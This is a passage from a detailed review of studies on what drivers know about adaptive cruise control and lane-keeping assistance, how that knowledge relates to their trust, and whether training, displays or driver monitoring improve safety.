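These two drivers, a sceptic and an optimist, know the same amount about ACC, but a percentage score can make either look better informed. On a test listing 20 things ACC can do and 30 it can't, the sceptic gets 32 answers right and the optimist 28. If the test lists 30 things ACC can do and 20 it can't, the scores are reversed. Only the optimist is an obvious candidate for over-trust, because she believes ACC can do most of the things it can't.

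If drivers also rate their confidence, researchers can measure sensitivity more finely. Counting only the most confident "yes" answers gives a low hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, and both rise as researchers include less confident answers. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures sensitivity. The AUC equals the chance that the driver rates a randomly chosen true capability as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. On the usual assumption of normal distributions, the optimist and the sceptic both have an AUC of about 0.66.

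### Owners and non-owners

*Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) compared 102 people whose cars had ACC or lane-keeping assistance with 262 who had never used either. The participants lived in the United States and Canada and took the survey between April 2020 and January 2021. A third of the owners had Toyotas and only two had Teslas, so the results mostly concern ordinary systems of that time.

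The participants responded to 51 items about ACC and 38 about lane-keeping assistance. Some items were statements about functions, such as that ACC "has full braking power". For others, participants judged whether the system might have difficulty in a situation such as glare or a stationary vehicle in the lane. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers recoded every item as a capability, so saying that glare was no problem for lane-keeping assistance counted as accepting a false capability.

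To measure trust, DeGuzman and Donmez asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements: they could trust the system, it was reliable, it was dependable, they were confident in it, and they were familiar with it. They left familiarity out of the trust score because its ratings did not follow the same pattern as the other four.

| | ACC owners | ACC non-owners | Lane-keeping owners | Lane-keeping non-owners |
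|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

Owners were not significantly better than non-owners at telling true capabilities from false ones, and neither group did much better than guessing. But owners were significantly more inclined to call both systems capable, and trusted them more.

Participants mostly erred in the dangerous direction, by overestimating the system. They were wrong 39% to 45% of the time on questions where a wrong answer meant overestimating it, compared with less than 25% where a wrong answer meant underestimating it. They were fairly sure of their wrong answers, with an average confidence of 4.5 to 5.6 out of 7. More than a third of both groups thought that lane-keeping assistance would carry out evasive steering manoeuvres.

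The comparison between owners and non-owners has weaknesses. Owners answered about their own car, but non-owners answered about "any" system, which could mean at least one system or all of them. DeGuzman and Donmez checked owners' answers against the car's manual, but they treated common limits, such as difficulty detecting stopped vehicles, as limits of every car even if the manual didn't mention them. An owner whose ACC did brake for stopped vehicles would lose marks for saying so and would also look biased. The survey also doesn't show that owning a system makes people optimistic about it, because optimists may be more likely to buy one.

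### Knowledge and trust among non-owners

Among non-owners, the correlation between sensitivity and trust was −0.29 for ACC and −0.17 for lane-keeping assistance. Better-informed people trusted the systems less, but differences in knowledge accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust for ACC and 3% for lane-keeping assistance.

DeGuzman and Donmez then estimated the effects of sensitivity and bias together, controlling for age, education, income, familiarity with technology and the number of ways people had learned about the systems. For owners, they also controlled for frequency of use.

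| Change in trust (standard error) | Non-owners | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| ACC, AUC higher by 0.1 | −0.16 (0.04) | −0.09 (0.06) |
| Lane keeping, AUC higher by 0.1 | −0.14 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.08) |
| ACC, *c* higher by 1 | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.29 (0.18) |
| Lane keeping, *c* higher by 1 | −0.21 (0.05) | −0.27 (0.20) |

All four effects were statistically significant among non-owners, but small on a five-point scale. A non-owner with an AUC of 0.70 would trust ACC about 0.16 points less than one with an AUC of 0.60. The optimist in the example above would trust it about a quarter of a point more than the sceptic, even though both know the same amount.

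### Is there really no link among owners?

None of the four effects was significant among owners. DeGuzman and Donmez conclude that knowledge and bias do not significantly influence trust once drivers have experience with a system. The evidence for this is weak, but if true, it would matter a great deal for safety advice, because owners are the people who can over-rely on their cars.

DeGuzman and Donmez calculated that 26 people would be enough to detect the correlation they had found for ACC and 74 to detect the one for lane keeping, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. Both numbers are much too low. The usual approximation for the number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is:

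*n* ≈ [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]² + 3

The required sample is therefore about 91 people for a correlation of 0.29 and about 269 for one of 0.17. A sample of 26 would be large enough only if the correlation were at least about 0.53.

The analysis included 94 ACC owners, which gave it about an 81% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one among non-owners. For the 62 owners of lane-keeping assistance, the chance was only about 26%. DeGuzman and Donmez were therefore right that they had enough ACC owners and too few lane-keeping owners. But they needed more than four times as many lane-keeping owners as they had, not just the 12 more implied by their own figure. The ACC sample was also adequate only if the correlation was as strong among owners as among non-owners. If it were half as strong, the chance of detecting it would be about 29%.

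The estimates also give little reason to think that owners differ from non-owners. For ACC, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of sensitivity among owners runs from about −0.21 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the non-owners' figure of −0.16. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.34). The effect of bias was slightly larger among owners, and it missed significance only because the smaller sample made the estimate less precise. So the survey found a link among non-owners but did not establish whether there is one among owners.

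### What causes what?

Learning about a system's limits may lower trust in it, but the survey can't establish this. Trust could also affect how people answer, since someone who already trusts ACC and doesn't know how it copes with hills may guess that it copes well. Or a third factor, such as a cautious temperament, could lead people both to look up a system's limits and to distrust it.

The link between bias and trust is especially hard to interpret because the two measures overlap. A person who says that ACC can handle hills, glare and motorcycles has nearly said that it is reliable, and "the system is reliable" is one of the trust items, so some correlation is built into the questions. Sensitivity is a better test of whether knowledge lowers trust because it measures how well drivers tell true capabilities from false ones, rather than how favourable their answers are overall.

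About half of the participants rated their trust before the knowledge questions, and the rest rated it afterwards. Comparing the two groups could show whether merely thinking about 28 situations in which adaptive cruise control (ACC) might have difficulty makes people trust it less. An experiment that varies what drivers are told would be a better test of whether knowledge changes trust.

Even if knowledge does lower trust, the effect on behaviour may be slight. In a follow-up survey, 150 non-owners and 43 owners rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to do 13 other things at the wheel, from talking to passengers to sleeping. Among non-owners, each extra point of trust went with an increase of 0.14 in the average rating. Adding knowledge and bias to a model that already included trust did not improve its predictions. If knowledge lowers trust and lower trust in turn lowers the rating,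 raising a non-owner's AUC for ACC by 0.1 would lower her average rating by only about 0.02. Imagining that both systems were on, rather than neither, raised non-owners' average rating by 0.42. These are stated intentions, though, and people may not admit that they would text or watch a video while driving.

### Surveys of people who use the systems

A 2023 follow-up survey had a large enough sample to examine experienced drivers more closely. It covered 369 Canadians who had used both ACC and lane-keeping assistance. On average they recognised 42% of the nine system limits in the test, but rated their own understanding at 5.6 out of 7. These self-ratings did not correlate significantly with what the drivers knew.

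Drivers who thought they understood the systems well trusted them more, as did those who generally tended to trust technology. Actual knowledge of the limits did not predict trust. A sample of 369 people gives about a 91% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, so this null result is much stronger evidence than the earlier one. However, a test covering only nine limits is a rough measure of knowledge, and random error in the scores would make a real link look weaker.

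If this result is right, drivers may trust the car partly because they wrongly believe they know what it can do, and nothing has shown them otherwise. The AAA Foundation's 2023 survey is consistent with this, since the most frequent users of the systems had weak knowledge but high confidence.

The result was similar for the 287 Chinese owners of cars with newer functions, such as automatic lane changes. In *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers’ Mental Model of and Trust in Advanced ...*, Huang, Wang and colleagues rescored the owners' answers with a version of signal detection theory that allows for partial agreement. For example, a rating of 4 on the survey's six-point scale counted as 0.6 of a "yes". If the statement was true, that answer was scored as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a miss.

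These owners were very inclined to believe that functions existed. For ACC functions, the average *d′* was 0.4 and the average *c* was −1.1. A driver with those scores would accept about 90% of the real functions and 82% of the invented ones. (The paper prints the formulas for *d′* and *c* with their signs reversed, but interprets the results in the usual way.)

Sensitivity was not linked to trust for any of the four topics: ACC, lane centring, newer functions and limitations. Bias was linked to trust for the three function topics, but not for limitations. Owners with more trust were therefore more inclined to believe that their car could do something, but no less inclined to believe that it had limits.

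This pattern is evidence against the alternative explanation that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which would raise both their trust ratings and their apparent belief in the car's functions. Such people should also have agreed more readily that the car had limits, but Huang and colleagues found no link between trust and agreeing that it did. The explanation could still hold only if trusting owners were also reluctant to admit limits and the two tendencies cancelled out.

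The finding on sensitivity is less certain. The questionnaire had only 15 false statements across four topics, so each owner's *d′* is a rough estimate. Huang and colleagues also caution that their method can't show the direction of cause, and that higher trust may produce the bias.

### Middling knowledge, highest trust

The original analysis of the Chinese survey, *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, found a more complicated relationship when it compared trust across four knowledge groups at different levels of experience. Among owners with less than a month's experience, those with moderate knowledge trusted the systems most. Among owners with more than a year's experience, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

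The survey doesn't show that experience gradually erases the effect of knowledge, because each owner answered it only once, so the new and experienced users were different people. The best-informed group had just 27 members, and few of them can have been new users. The trust score also included the statement "I am familiar with the ADAS system" (advanced driver assistance systems), which DeGuzman and Donmez had dropped because it seemed to measure something else. An owner who felt more familiar with the car after a year would get a higher trust score even if she trusted it no more than before.

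The researchers suggest that the least informed owners trusted the systems less because they tended to be older. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the analysis already allowed for it. Their explanation for the best-informed owners, that these owners probably knew more about the systems' limits, is more convincing.

### Knowing what a system does and knowing its limits

Trust could peak at moderate knowledge if people learn what a system can do before they learn what it can't. Suppose, for example, that ACC can handle six out of ten kinds of situation, and that a driver's trust depends on how many she expects it to handle.

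A newcomer who gives ACC a 50% chance of handling each of the ten situations expects it to handle five. If she learns only about the six it handles, her expectation rises to eight. If she learns only about the four it can't handle, her expectation falls to three. If she learns about all ten, she expects it to handle six, so complete knowledge makes her slightly more trusting than she was at the start. But a newcomer who starts at 80% expects ACC to handle eight, so complete knowledge makes her less trusting.

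Knowledge need not lower trust, because its effect depends on what people learn and what they believed before. Among the non-owners in DeGuzman and Donmez's study, most mistakes were overestimates, so the better-informed people were largely those who had avoided overestimating the systems. They trusted the systems less, as one would expect from the example.

Other results fit this account. Reagan and colleagues (2023) found that drivers who could describe a system trusted it more. A driver can describe what ACC is for without knowing any of its limits. Even after controlling for knowledge and bias, DeGuzman and Donmez found that non-owners who had learned about the systems in at least two ways, such as from friends and websites, trusted them about 0.3 points more than those who had used one way or none. The researchers suggest that these people had learned basic information about what the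 systems were for.

The pattern was reversed among owners of lane-keeping assistance. Those who had used three or more ways of learning about it trusted it 0.45 points less. DeGuzman and Donmez think that owners may look for information after the car does something unexpected, and then discover more of its limits. This is a guess, but it illustrates why counting sources of information is a poor substitute for asking what people learned from them. Owners who used ACC on most trips also trusted it somewhat less than those who used it rarely, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

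The main evidence against the account comes from Huang and colleagues, who scored knowledge of functions and knowledge of limits separately and found that neither was linked to trust. This is not a strong objection because they used so few false statements. A better test would ask experienced drivers many questions about both the functions and the limits of the system in their own car.

### Can behaviour reveal what a driver knows?

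Researchers can't give every driver a long knowledge test, so it would be useful to infer drivers' knowledge from how they drive. In *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers’ Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Hungund, McDonough and colleagues (2024) tried this with 65 people in driving simulators at two sites.

The researchers wanted participants with a wide range of knowledge, so people who already knew something about ACC saw 13 slides on how it works and where it fails, while novices saw only three basic slides. Everyone then took a 20-item true-or-false test and made three drives with ACC. Some events during the drives, such as fog, a group of cyclists or an oncoming vehicle in the driver's lane, were beyond the system's abilities. Others, such as pedestrians on the pavement, required no action. At times a recorded voice asked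 drivers to report the current set speed or to change a setting.

Hungund and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict each driver's test score. They trained the models on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in scores that each model explained.

| Information in the model | Without personal details | With personal details |
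|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Events that required no takeover | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Events that required a takeover | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Responses to spoken prompts | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Ratings of trust, confidence, acceptance and workload | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The most informative behaviour was where drivers looked, especially how often and how long they glanced at the road and the instrument panel. Speed, braking and crashes were useful mainly when the driver had to take over. Hungund and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising eye movements and combining several measures.

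The low figures in the middle column suggest that behaviour alone reveals rather little about a driver's knowledge of ACC. Most of the models improved greatly when they included personal details such as age, ethnicity, driving experience and which site the person had visited. But these details help to predict who is likely to know about ACC, so the improvement doesn't show that behaviour reveals what a driver knows.

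Trust was also a poor predictor of drivers' knowledge. It was among the more useful ratings, but in the model without personal details, all the ratings together explained only 5% of the variation in knowledge. The model's ranking of measures by usefulness doesn't show whether better-informed drivers trusted ACC more or less.

All of these figures are uncertain, because a fifth of 65 people is only 13, and one or two unusual drivers could change *R*² considerably. The researchers also seem to have chosen the models' settings by how well the models performed on the test data, which tends to make results look too good.

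The training may also have affected the eye movements. The better-informed group had seen labelled pictures of the ACC controls, while the novices had seen the same controls without labels. A novice who kept looking at the instrument panel after a spoken prompt may have been trying to work out which button to press.

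## Does teaching drivers the limits lower trust and improve safety?

Learning a system's limits can lower a driver's trust or raise it. Experiments that gave people different information about the same system have found both results, partly because they compared accurate information with different alternatives. There is less evidence on safety. Drivers who knew what to expect often paid more attention or took over sooner, but few experiments have shown that they crashed less.

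### Three descriptions of one system

In 2013 Beggiato and Krems published an experiment in which 51 people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control (ACC). The correct description covered the problems drivers would meet. The idealised one left these problems out, and the overcritical one added problems that never occurred. Each group of 17 then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, all with identical ACC.

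The dissertation that covers this experiment, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes how trust developed in each group.

| Description | Trust at the start | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | In between | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | Highest | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Overcritical | Lowest | Rose steadily |

Over the three drives, the people given correct warnings gained trust, while those given no warnings lost it as they ran into problems that nobody had mentioned. Measuring trust only at the start would have led the researchers to conclude that warnings lower it.

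The descriptions also affected how drivers divided their attention. Participants did a visual search task while driving, and the researchers used how fast they worked on it as a sign of how alert they were to the road. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly when a situation arose that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only on later drives, after they had met the problem once. The correct description therefore helped most on the first encounter, which is especially important if that encounter is with a stopped vehicle on a fast road.

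Drivers began to forget problems that did not occur, and by the second drive they were paying less attention in the situations where those problems were supposed to arise. This did no harm when the problem was invented, but a driver can't tell an invented problem from a real one that she hasn't met yet, so she would probably relax about both.

### Playing down the limits

An optimistic introduction can also make drivers less careful. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) summarises a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who trained two groups to use the same automated driving system. One group's training made takeovers seem unlikely and not very critical, while the other's emphasised the system's limits more.

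The group given optimistic training trusted the system more. Drivers with higher trust looked less at the road and more at a display showing another task. The optimistic group also took longer to respond when a stationary vehicle ahead required them to take over.

This experiment is the clearest case in which lower trust went with safer behaviour, and because the researchers assigned the training, it probably caused the difference. But one group's training stressed the system's limits and the other's played them down. Without a third group that heard a neutral account, the experiment can't show whether the first training lowered trust or the second raised it. It is also unclear whether higher trust made drivers slower to take over. Drivers who have just heard that takeovers are rare may be slow to recognise when one is needed, regardless of how much they trust the car.

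Russell and colleagues gave half of their 96 drivers a description that did not match the steering's actual capability, which separated the effect of the description from the effect of the car itself. The optimistic description affected where drivers kept their hands, but had no significant effect on their trust or response times.

The results for where drivers looked are more surprising. On the test track, participants had to text, watch a video or simply drive. When the steering was highly capable, those given the optimistic description looked away from the road for about 6 percentage points more of the time than those given the cautious one. When the steering was limited, the optimistic description made no significant difference, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Perhaps drivers who had heard that the steering was good looked away more only if their experience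 of the car seemed to confirm it. By then they had driven it for about 45 minutes on public roads, which is long enough to notice poor steering but not to learn how a car responds to rare hazards.

After the experiment's surprise event, too, drivers' behaviour improved but their trust ratings did not change significantly, so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. The odds that a driver had her hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half, and the share of time drivers spent looking away fell by about 3 percentage points.

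### An explanation that raised trust

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) found in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* that people trusted a system more after learning about its weaknesses. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car as it drove itself around the University of Warwick campus at 10 to 30 mph. They could not steer or brake, but they held an emergency stop button.

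A complete ride took about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction and a traffic light that the car could not detect in fog. The high-capability system could handle four of the five hazards and the low-capability system only one. Participants earned a point for every second in automated mode. They gained 200 points for a necessary stop, lost 200 for an unnecessary one, and lost 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

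Of the 56 participants, 48 finished. Of these, 33 took one ride without any information and a second after a researcher read them an explanation of the system. The explanation included reasons as well as rules. For example, participants heard that the supplier had saved money on the camera, that such cameras work poorly in rain, fog or bright light, and that the car might not be able to determine who has priority at a roundabout.

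| | Low capability, before | Low capability, after | High capability, before | High capability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Participants who had an accident | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 6 or 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Unnecessary stops per ride | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Trust rose significantly (*p* < 0.001). Accidents fell significantly for the low-capability system but hardly changed for the high-capability one, where there was less room for improvement. The paper gives two different averages for accidents on the high-capability group's first ride. Most accidents happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all.

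The fall from 21 accidents to 8 is large, and the explanation probably contributed to it. But participants always received the explanation before their second ride, when they already had some practice with the button and had seen at least one thing go wrong. The other 15 participants took two rides with no explanation, and their average trust did not change. However, they switched from one system to the other between rides, so their results don't show what effect a second ride in the same car would have had.

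The order of events also makes the rise in trust hard to interpret. Everyone in the low-capability group gave their first rating just after a crash, but 13 of the 21 gave their second after a ride without one. Those 13 might have trusted the car more simply because the ride had gone better.

Khastgir and colleagues regard unnecessary stops as a sign of distrust, so the increase in such stops in the low-capability group seems to contradict the increase in trust. There are two simpler explanations. All of that group's first rides ended early in a crash, which left less time for unnecessary stops. The scoring also made it sensible to stop even when a crash was unlikely. If *p* is the chance that the car is about to crash, pressing the button earns 200*p* − 200(1 − *p*) points on average, and not pressing it earns −10,000*p*. Ignoring the points for time, pressing is better when *p* is above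 200/10,400, or about 2%. A participant who had just learned how poor the camera was therefore had good reason to press the button often, regardless of how much she trusted the car.

It is also doubtful whether the explanation improved calibration. Before it, participants rated the better system 22 points higher than the worse one. Afterwards the gap was 5 points, although the better system still handled four hazards and the worse one handled only one. Khastgir and colleagues see the similar ratings as a sign that knowledge can produce high trust at either level of capability, but if trust had matched capability, the ratings should have stayed further apart.

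The definition of trust given to participants, that the system "does what it says on the box", may explain this. If a researcher says that a car has a cheap camera and will struggle in fog, and it then does, the car has met that definition. A participant may therefore rate the car highly only because the description was accurate, without having expected the car to cope.

### Why the results disagree

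These experiments all gave people information about limits, but they differed in other ways that could reverse the effect on trust.

Whether teaching drivers the limits appears to lower trust depends partly on what the comparison group believed. Beggiato and Krems compared a correct description with an idealised one, and Körber and colleagues compared training that stressed the limits with training that played them down. Drivers who know the limits will seem distrustful compared with drivers who have heard only good things. Khastgir and colleagues compared participants' trust with their own ratings just after a bad ride, when the low-capability group rated their trust at 32 out of 100. New information had much more room to raise their trust than to lower it.

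This fits the previous section's example, in which complete knowledge could raise or lower trust depending on what the driver had expected. Drivers who have never used ACC or lane-keeping assistance tend to overestimate them, so accurate information should usually lower their trust on the road, at least at first.

Drivers who hear only about a system's failures may come to expect failure everywhere. This could explain why a balanced account raised trust in the Warwick experiment. Khastgir and colleagues say they explained both capabilities and limits, but the two extracts they print from their script are mostly about limits, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. They think it mattered more that people learned why the system failed, because this let them work out where else it might fail.

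Teaching drivers the system's limits has had mixed results. DeGuzman describes an experiment in which Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) gave drivers details of how the sensors work and how far they reach. These drivers were no better at deciding when they would have to take over than drivers who were told nothing about the system. Drivers may find a rule such as "cameras work poorly in fog" easier to apply than a diagram of sensor ranges, especially when they have only a few seconds to think.

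A warning affects trust differently once the driver has seen the failure it describes. This is the best-supported explanation for why trust rose in Beggiato and Krems's correctly informed group, whose car failed as often as the other groups' cars did, but in the way they had expected.

A simulator experiment with 47 drivers of a Level 3 car points the same way. Half of them learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors, and that the car would then pull over and stop. They practised this once. The training did not significantly lower their trust before the main drive (5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the others). When the fault occurred, average trust among uninformed drivers dropped from 5.6 to 5.1 and then recovered. Among informed drivers it barely moved, from 5.8 to 5.7. Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, and the analysis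 tested the change within each group but not whether the two changes differed. The fault was also harmless because the car stopped itself, whereas an ACC system that doesn't respond to a stopped vehicle leaves the driver to brake.

In the 2013 experiment, readers of the idealised description trusted the system more only until they had driven for a while. Experiments that end after the training will therefore tend to find that warnings lower trust, while those that continue through a failure will tend to find that warnings raise it. After hearing a warning at the dealership, real owners often drive for a long time, possibly years, without meeting the limit, so their trust is more likely to rise because they forget the warning than because events confirm it.

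### When lower trust is an improvement

Suppose a driver thinks her car has a 90% chance of braking for a stopped vehicle, both in a slow queue and on a fast road. In fact, it always brakes in the queue and never on the fast road. Training could change her expectations in different ways.

| After training | Slow queue | Fast road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
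| She learns the limit | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| She becomes wary of the whole system | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The driver's average trust falls by the same amount whether she learns the limit or just becomes wary of everything. If she learns the limit, the fall is an improvement because she trusts the car less only in the situation where it fails. If she becomes wary of everything, she is somewhat safer on the fast road, but she may also stop using ACC in queues, where it works. If she has always braked as soon as she sees a stopped vehicle, neither change affects her safety.

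DeGuzman tested which of these changes training produces. In an online study, 62 Canadian drivers watched 16 dashcam clips and explained what they would do if they were using adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Eight clips showed a visible reason to take over, and the systems should have worked in the other eight. The drivers rated their trust for each clip before a training video, just after it, and four to nine weeks later.

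Trust fell for both kinds of clip and was still lower several weeks later. The training had some of the intended effect, but it also made people warier of situations the systems could handle. This side effect was modest, since average trust in those situations stayed between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale.

Drivers who had never used the systems also became better at telling which clips called for a takeover, but experienced drivers did not improve significantly. All participants saw a video, and all saw the same 16 clips each time, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice.

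### Listing limits or stressing responsibility

DeGuzman mainly aimed to compare two kinds of training. One, used in owner's manuals and most training based on them, lists situations in which a system may fail. The other teaches drivers that the system is fallible in general and that they must watch the road at all times.

Both videos in the online study lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining what the two systems do and what their sensors can detect, based on a 2021 Toyota Corolla. The limitation-focused video then described 20 situations in which ACC may not work and 21 in which lane-keeping assistance may not. The responsibility-focused video showed only two situations. In one, a driver looking at her phone hits a slower car that cuts in, and the video then replays the scene with the driver watching the road and braking in time. The other shows a car drifting out of its lane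 where the markings are missing, first with an inattentive driver and then with an attentive one.

People who had just watched a list of 41 limits were no better at identifying real limits than people who had seen two examples. They were just more likely to say that the systems would fail, whether or not this was true, so the list changed their response bias but not their sensitivity. They were also more likely to say that they would take over, whether or not they needed to. By the follow-up session, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either tendency.

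The long list put some people off. Among drivers who had never used the systems, 44% of those who saw the list became less interested in using them, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. With about 16 people per group, this difference was not statistically significant, but the interviews support it. One participant complained of "just too many negative possibilities" and another could not see what the benefits were.

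DeGuzman also reports that the limitation-focused group had lower trust in situations the systems could handle, and suggests that the number of limits may have caused this. But the analysis averaged each group's ratings over all three sessions, including the one before the video, so the groups may already have differed at the start.

Learning the limits can encourage distraction. Two people who had seen the list said they would feel more comfortable doing other things in situations where the system should work, and one compared such a situation to a green light. It is reasonable to infer from a list of exceptions that the system will work everywhere else, but this is dangerous with partial automation because no list is complete. Of the 62 participants overall, nine said they would do more distracting things after the training, and about twice as many said they would do fewer.

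These were only stated intentions, so DeGuzman followed up with a simulator experiment. Of the 40 participants, 13 saw a limitation-focused video, 13 saw a responsibility-focused one, and 14 saw neither. All had an attention monitor that showed a warning icon when they looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. They could earn a bonus for driving well and for doing well at a tablet task that involved scrolling through a list of phrases.

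Each participant went through eight events in which the car had to slow down. In four of them, ACC could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision. Half of the events involved a vehicle changing lanes in front of the participant, which both videos had covered, and half involved traffic braking ahead, which neither had.

The responsibility-focused training worked better on several measures:

- Before there was any sign of trouble, this group made 75% fewer long glances at the tablet (three seconds or more) than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limitation-focused group.
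- As an event developed, they spent more time looking at the warning signs, such as a car closing in on a slow truck, than the limitation-focused group did.
- When they took over, they did so earlier than both other groups, including in the events that the video had not covered.

The limitation-focused training did not clearly improve any measure of attention or takeover compared with no training. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 13 or 14 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences (more than one standard deviation).

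The result is promising for responsibility-focused training, but it is not yet strong evidence that the training improves safety. Participants who took over earlier did not end up with a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, which was DeGuzman's overall measure of safe driving. There were only 16 collisions, too few to compare between groups. DeGuzman also tested about 20 measures, so one of them might well have shown a difference by chance. Chance is less likely to have favoured the same group on all the measures that differed, although some of those measures are closely related. The drives also took place right after the training, when participants would easily remember a video about crashing while looking at a phone.

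Stressing the driver's responsibility does not have to lower trust. DeGuzman cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who added information about the driver's role to training that already covered the limits of ACC. Drivers who received this information used and trusted ACC more than those who received only the basic training. Perhaps knowing what they had to do made the limits less alarming. The extra use is a benefit only if those drivers also supervised the system properly.

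Combining the two approaches may therefore work best. In DeGuzman's simulator experiment, responsibility-focused training had additional benefits in the lane-change events, which the video had covered. Drivers who received this training spent less time looking at the tablet than the untrained group and were much more likely to prepare for the event, for example by moving a foot towards the brake. This suggests that a vivid example of a limit can help, even if a list of 41 limits doesn't. For ACC, the obvious example would be the stopped vehicle revealed by a lane change.

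The content of the training seems to matter more than its format. DeGuzman reports that Noble and colleagues (2019) found videos based on an owner's manual no better than the manual itself, as measured by drivers' knowledge of the limits and how long they looked away from the road. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, by contrast, the emphasis of the materials clearly changed what drivers expected the car to do.

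Neither approach will help drivers who never see the training. Casner and Hutchins (2019) recommend teaching drivers 26 topics, based on experience with training pilots. But drivers, unlike pilots, don't have to complete the training. Few people in the AAA Foundation's latest survey opened even a five-minute guide, so an eight-minute video would probably need to be part of the sale or the car's setup to reach most owners.

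### Displays and driver monitoring

Drivers forget what they have learned, and some in the Swedish test-track experiments crashed even after explicit instruction about the limits. A car can instead provide information when the driver needs it. Participants in the Warwick experiment noticed that their car did not do this, and one commented on the lack of warnings.

DeGuzman summarises several experiments with displays of this kind. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers the automation's current reliability, and Seppelt and Lee (2019) showed them how close ACC was to its limits, such as whether it could still brake hard enough to keep its distance. In both experiments, drivers took over faster when the automation reached a limit.

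He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) found that information about the surrounding traffic also helped. Adding it to a takeover request and information about the system's capabilities increased the minimum gap that drivers kept. But cars would have to communicate with each other to obtain accurate traffic information. In 2023 none of these displays was available to ordinary buyers.

A display also can't warn of a hazard that the car hasn't detected. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors detected the stationary car far too late for a display of detected hazards to have helped. A simpler display could still have helped in some cases. The car measures its own speed, so the display could warn the driver when the car is travelling too fast for ACC to respond to stationary vehicles.

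Unlike teaching, driver monitoring can draw a driver's attention back to the road whatever she believes about the car. GM's Super Cruise, for example, first flashes a green light on the steering wheel, then flashes red and adds a sound or vibration, and finally announces that it will switch off. In AAA's 2022 tests, which DeGuzman cites, the systems took an average of 4.1 to 8.1 seconds to alert a driver who was looking away. At 65 mph, a car covers about 120 to 235 metres in that time.

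Drivers can also satisfy a monitoring system without paying much attention. In DeGuzman's simulator, a 0.16-second glance at the road was enough to reset the timer, much as brief glances reset Ford's timer before the San Antonio crash. The simulator's monitor failed to show its visual warning in over a third of the cases where it should have.

Even perfect driver monitoring would only ensure that drivers look at the road, and nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were already doing that. Monitoring is best suited to drivers who are distracted or knowingly misuse the system. A driver who is watching a stopped vehicle and expects the car to brake needs to know that the car might not brake.

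## How is trust in driving automation measured?

The experiments in the previous sections found that trust rose, fell or did not change, but those findings are only as reliable as the measures used. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They ask drivers about it, or infer it from drivers' behaviour or bodily responses. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review, counts 30 measures: 16 kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behaviour and five physiological signals. Most commonly, researchers write their own questions for each study, often just one about how much people trust the system. A single question takes seconds to answer, but studies that word it differently are hard to compare.

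### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It grew out of a study reported in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), in which 120 people rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people judged how similar 30 of these words were to each other. The researchers then turned groups of similar words into 12 statements, without having any participants rate an actual machine.

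People rate each of the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12. Beggiato and colleagues used this scale to track trust in adaptive cruise control (ACC) over ten drives.

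The scale responds to how well a system works. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust in the car was about 1.6 standard deviations higher when it performed well. That is a large difference, but telling a good car from a bad one from a written description is an easy test.

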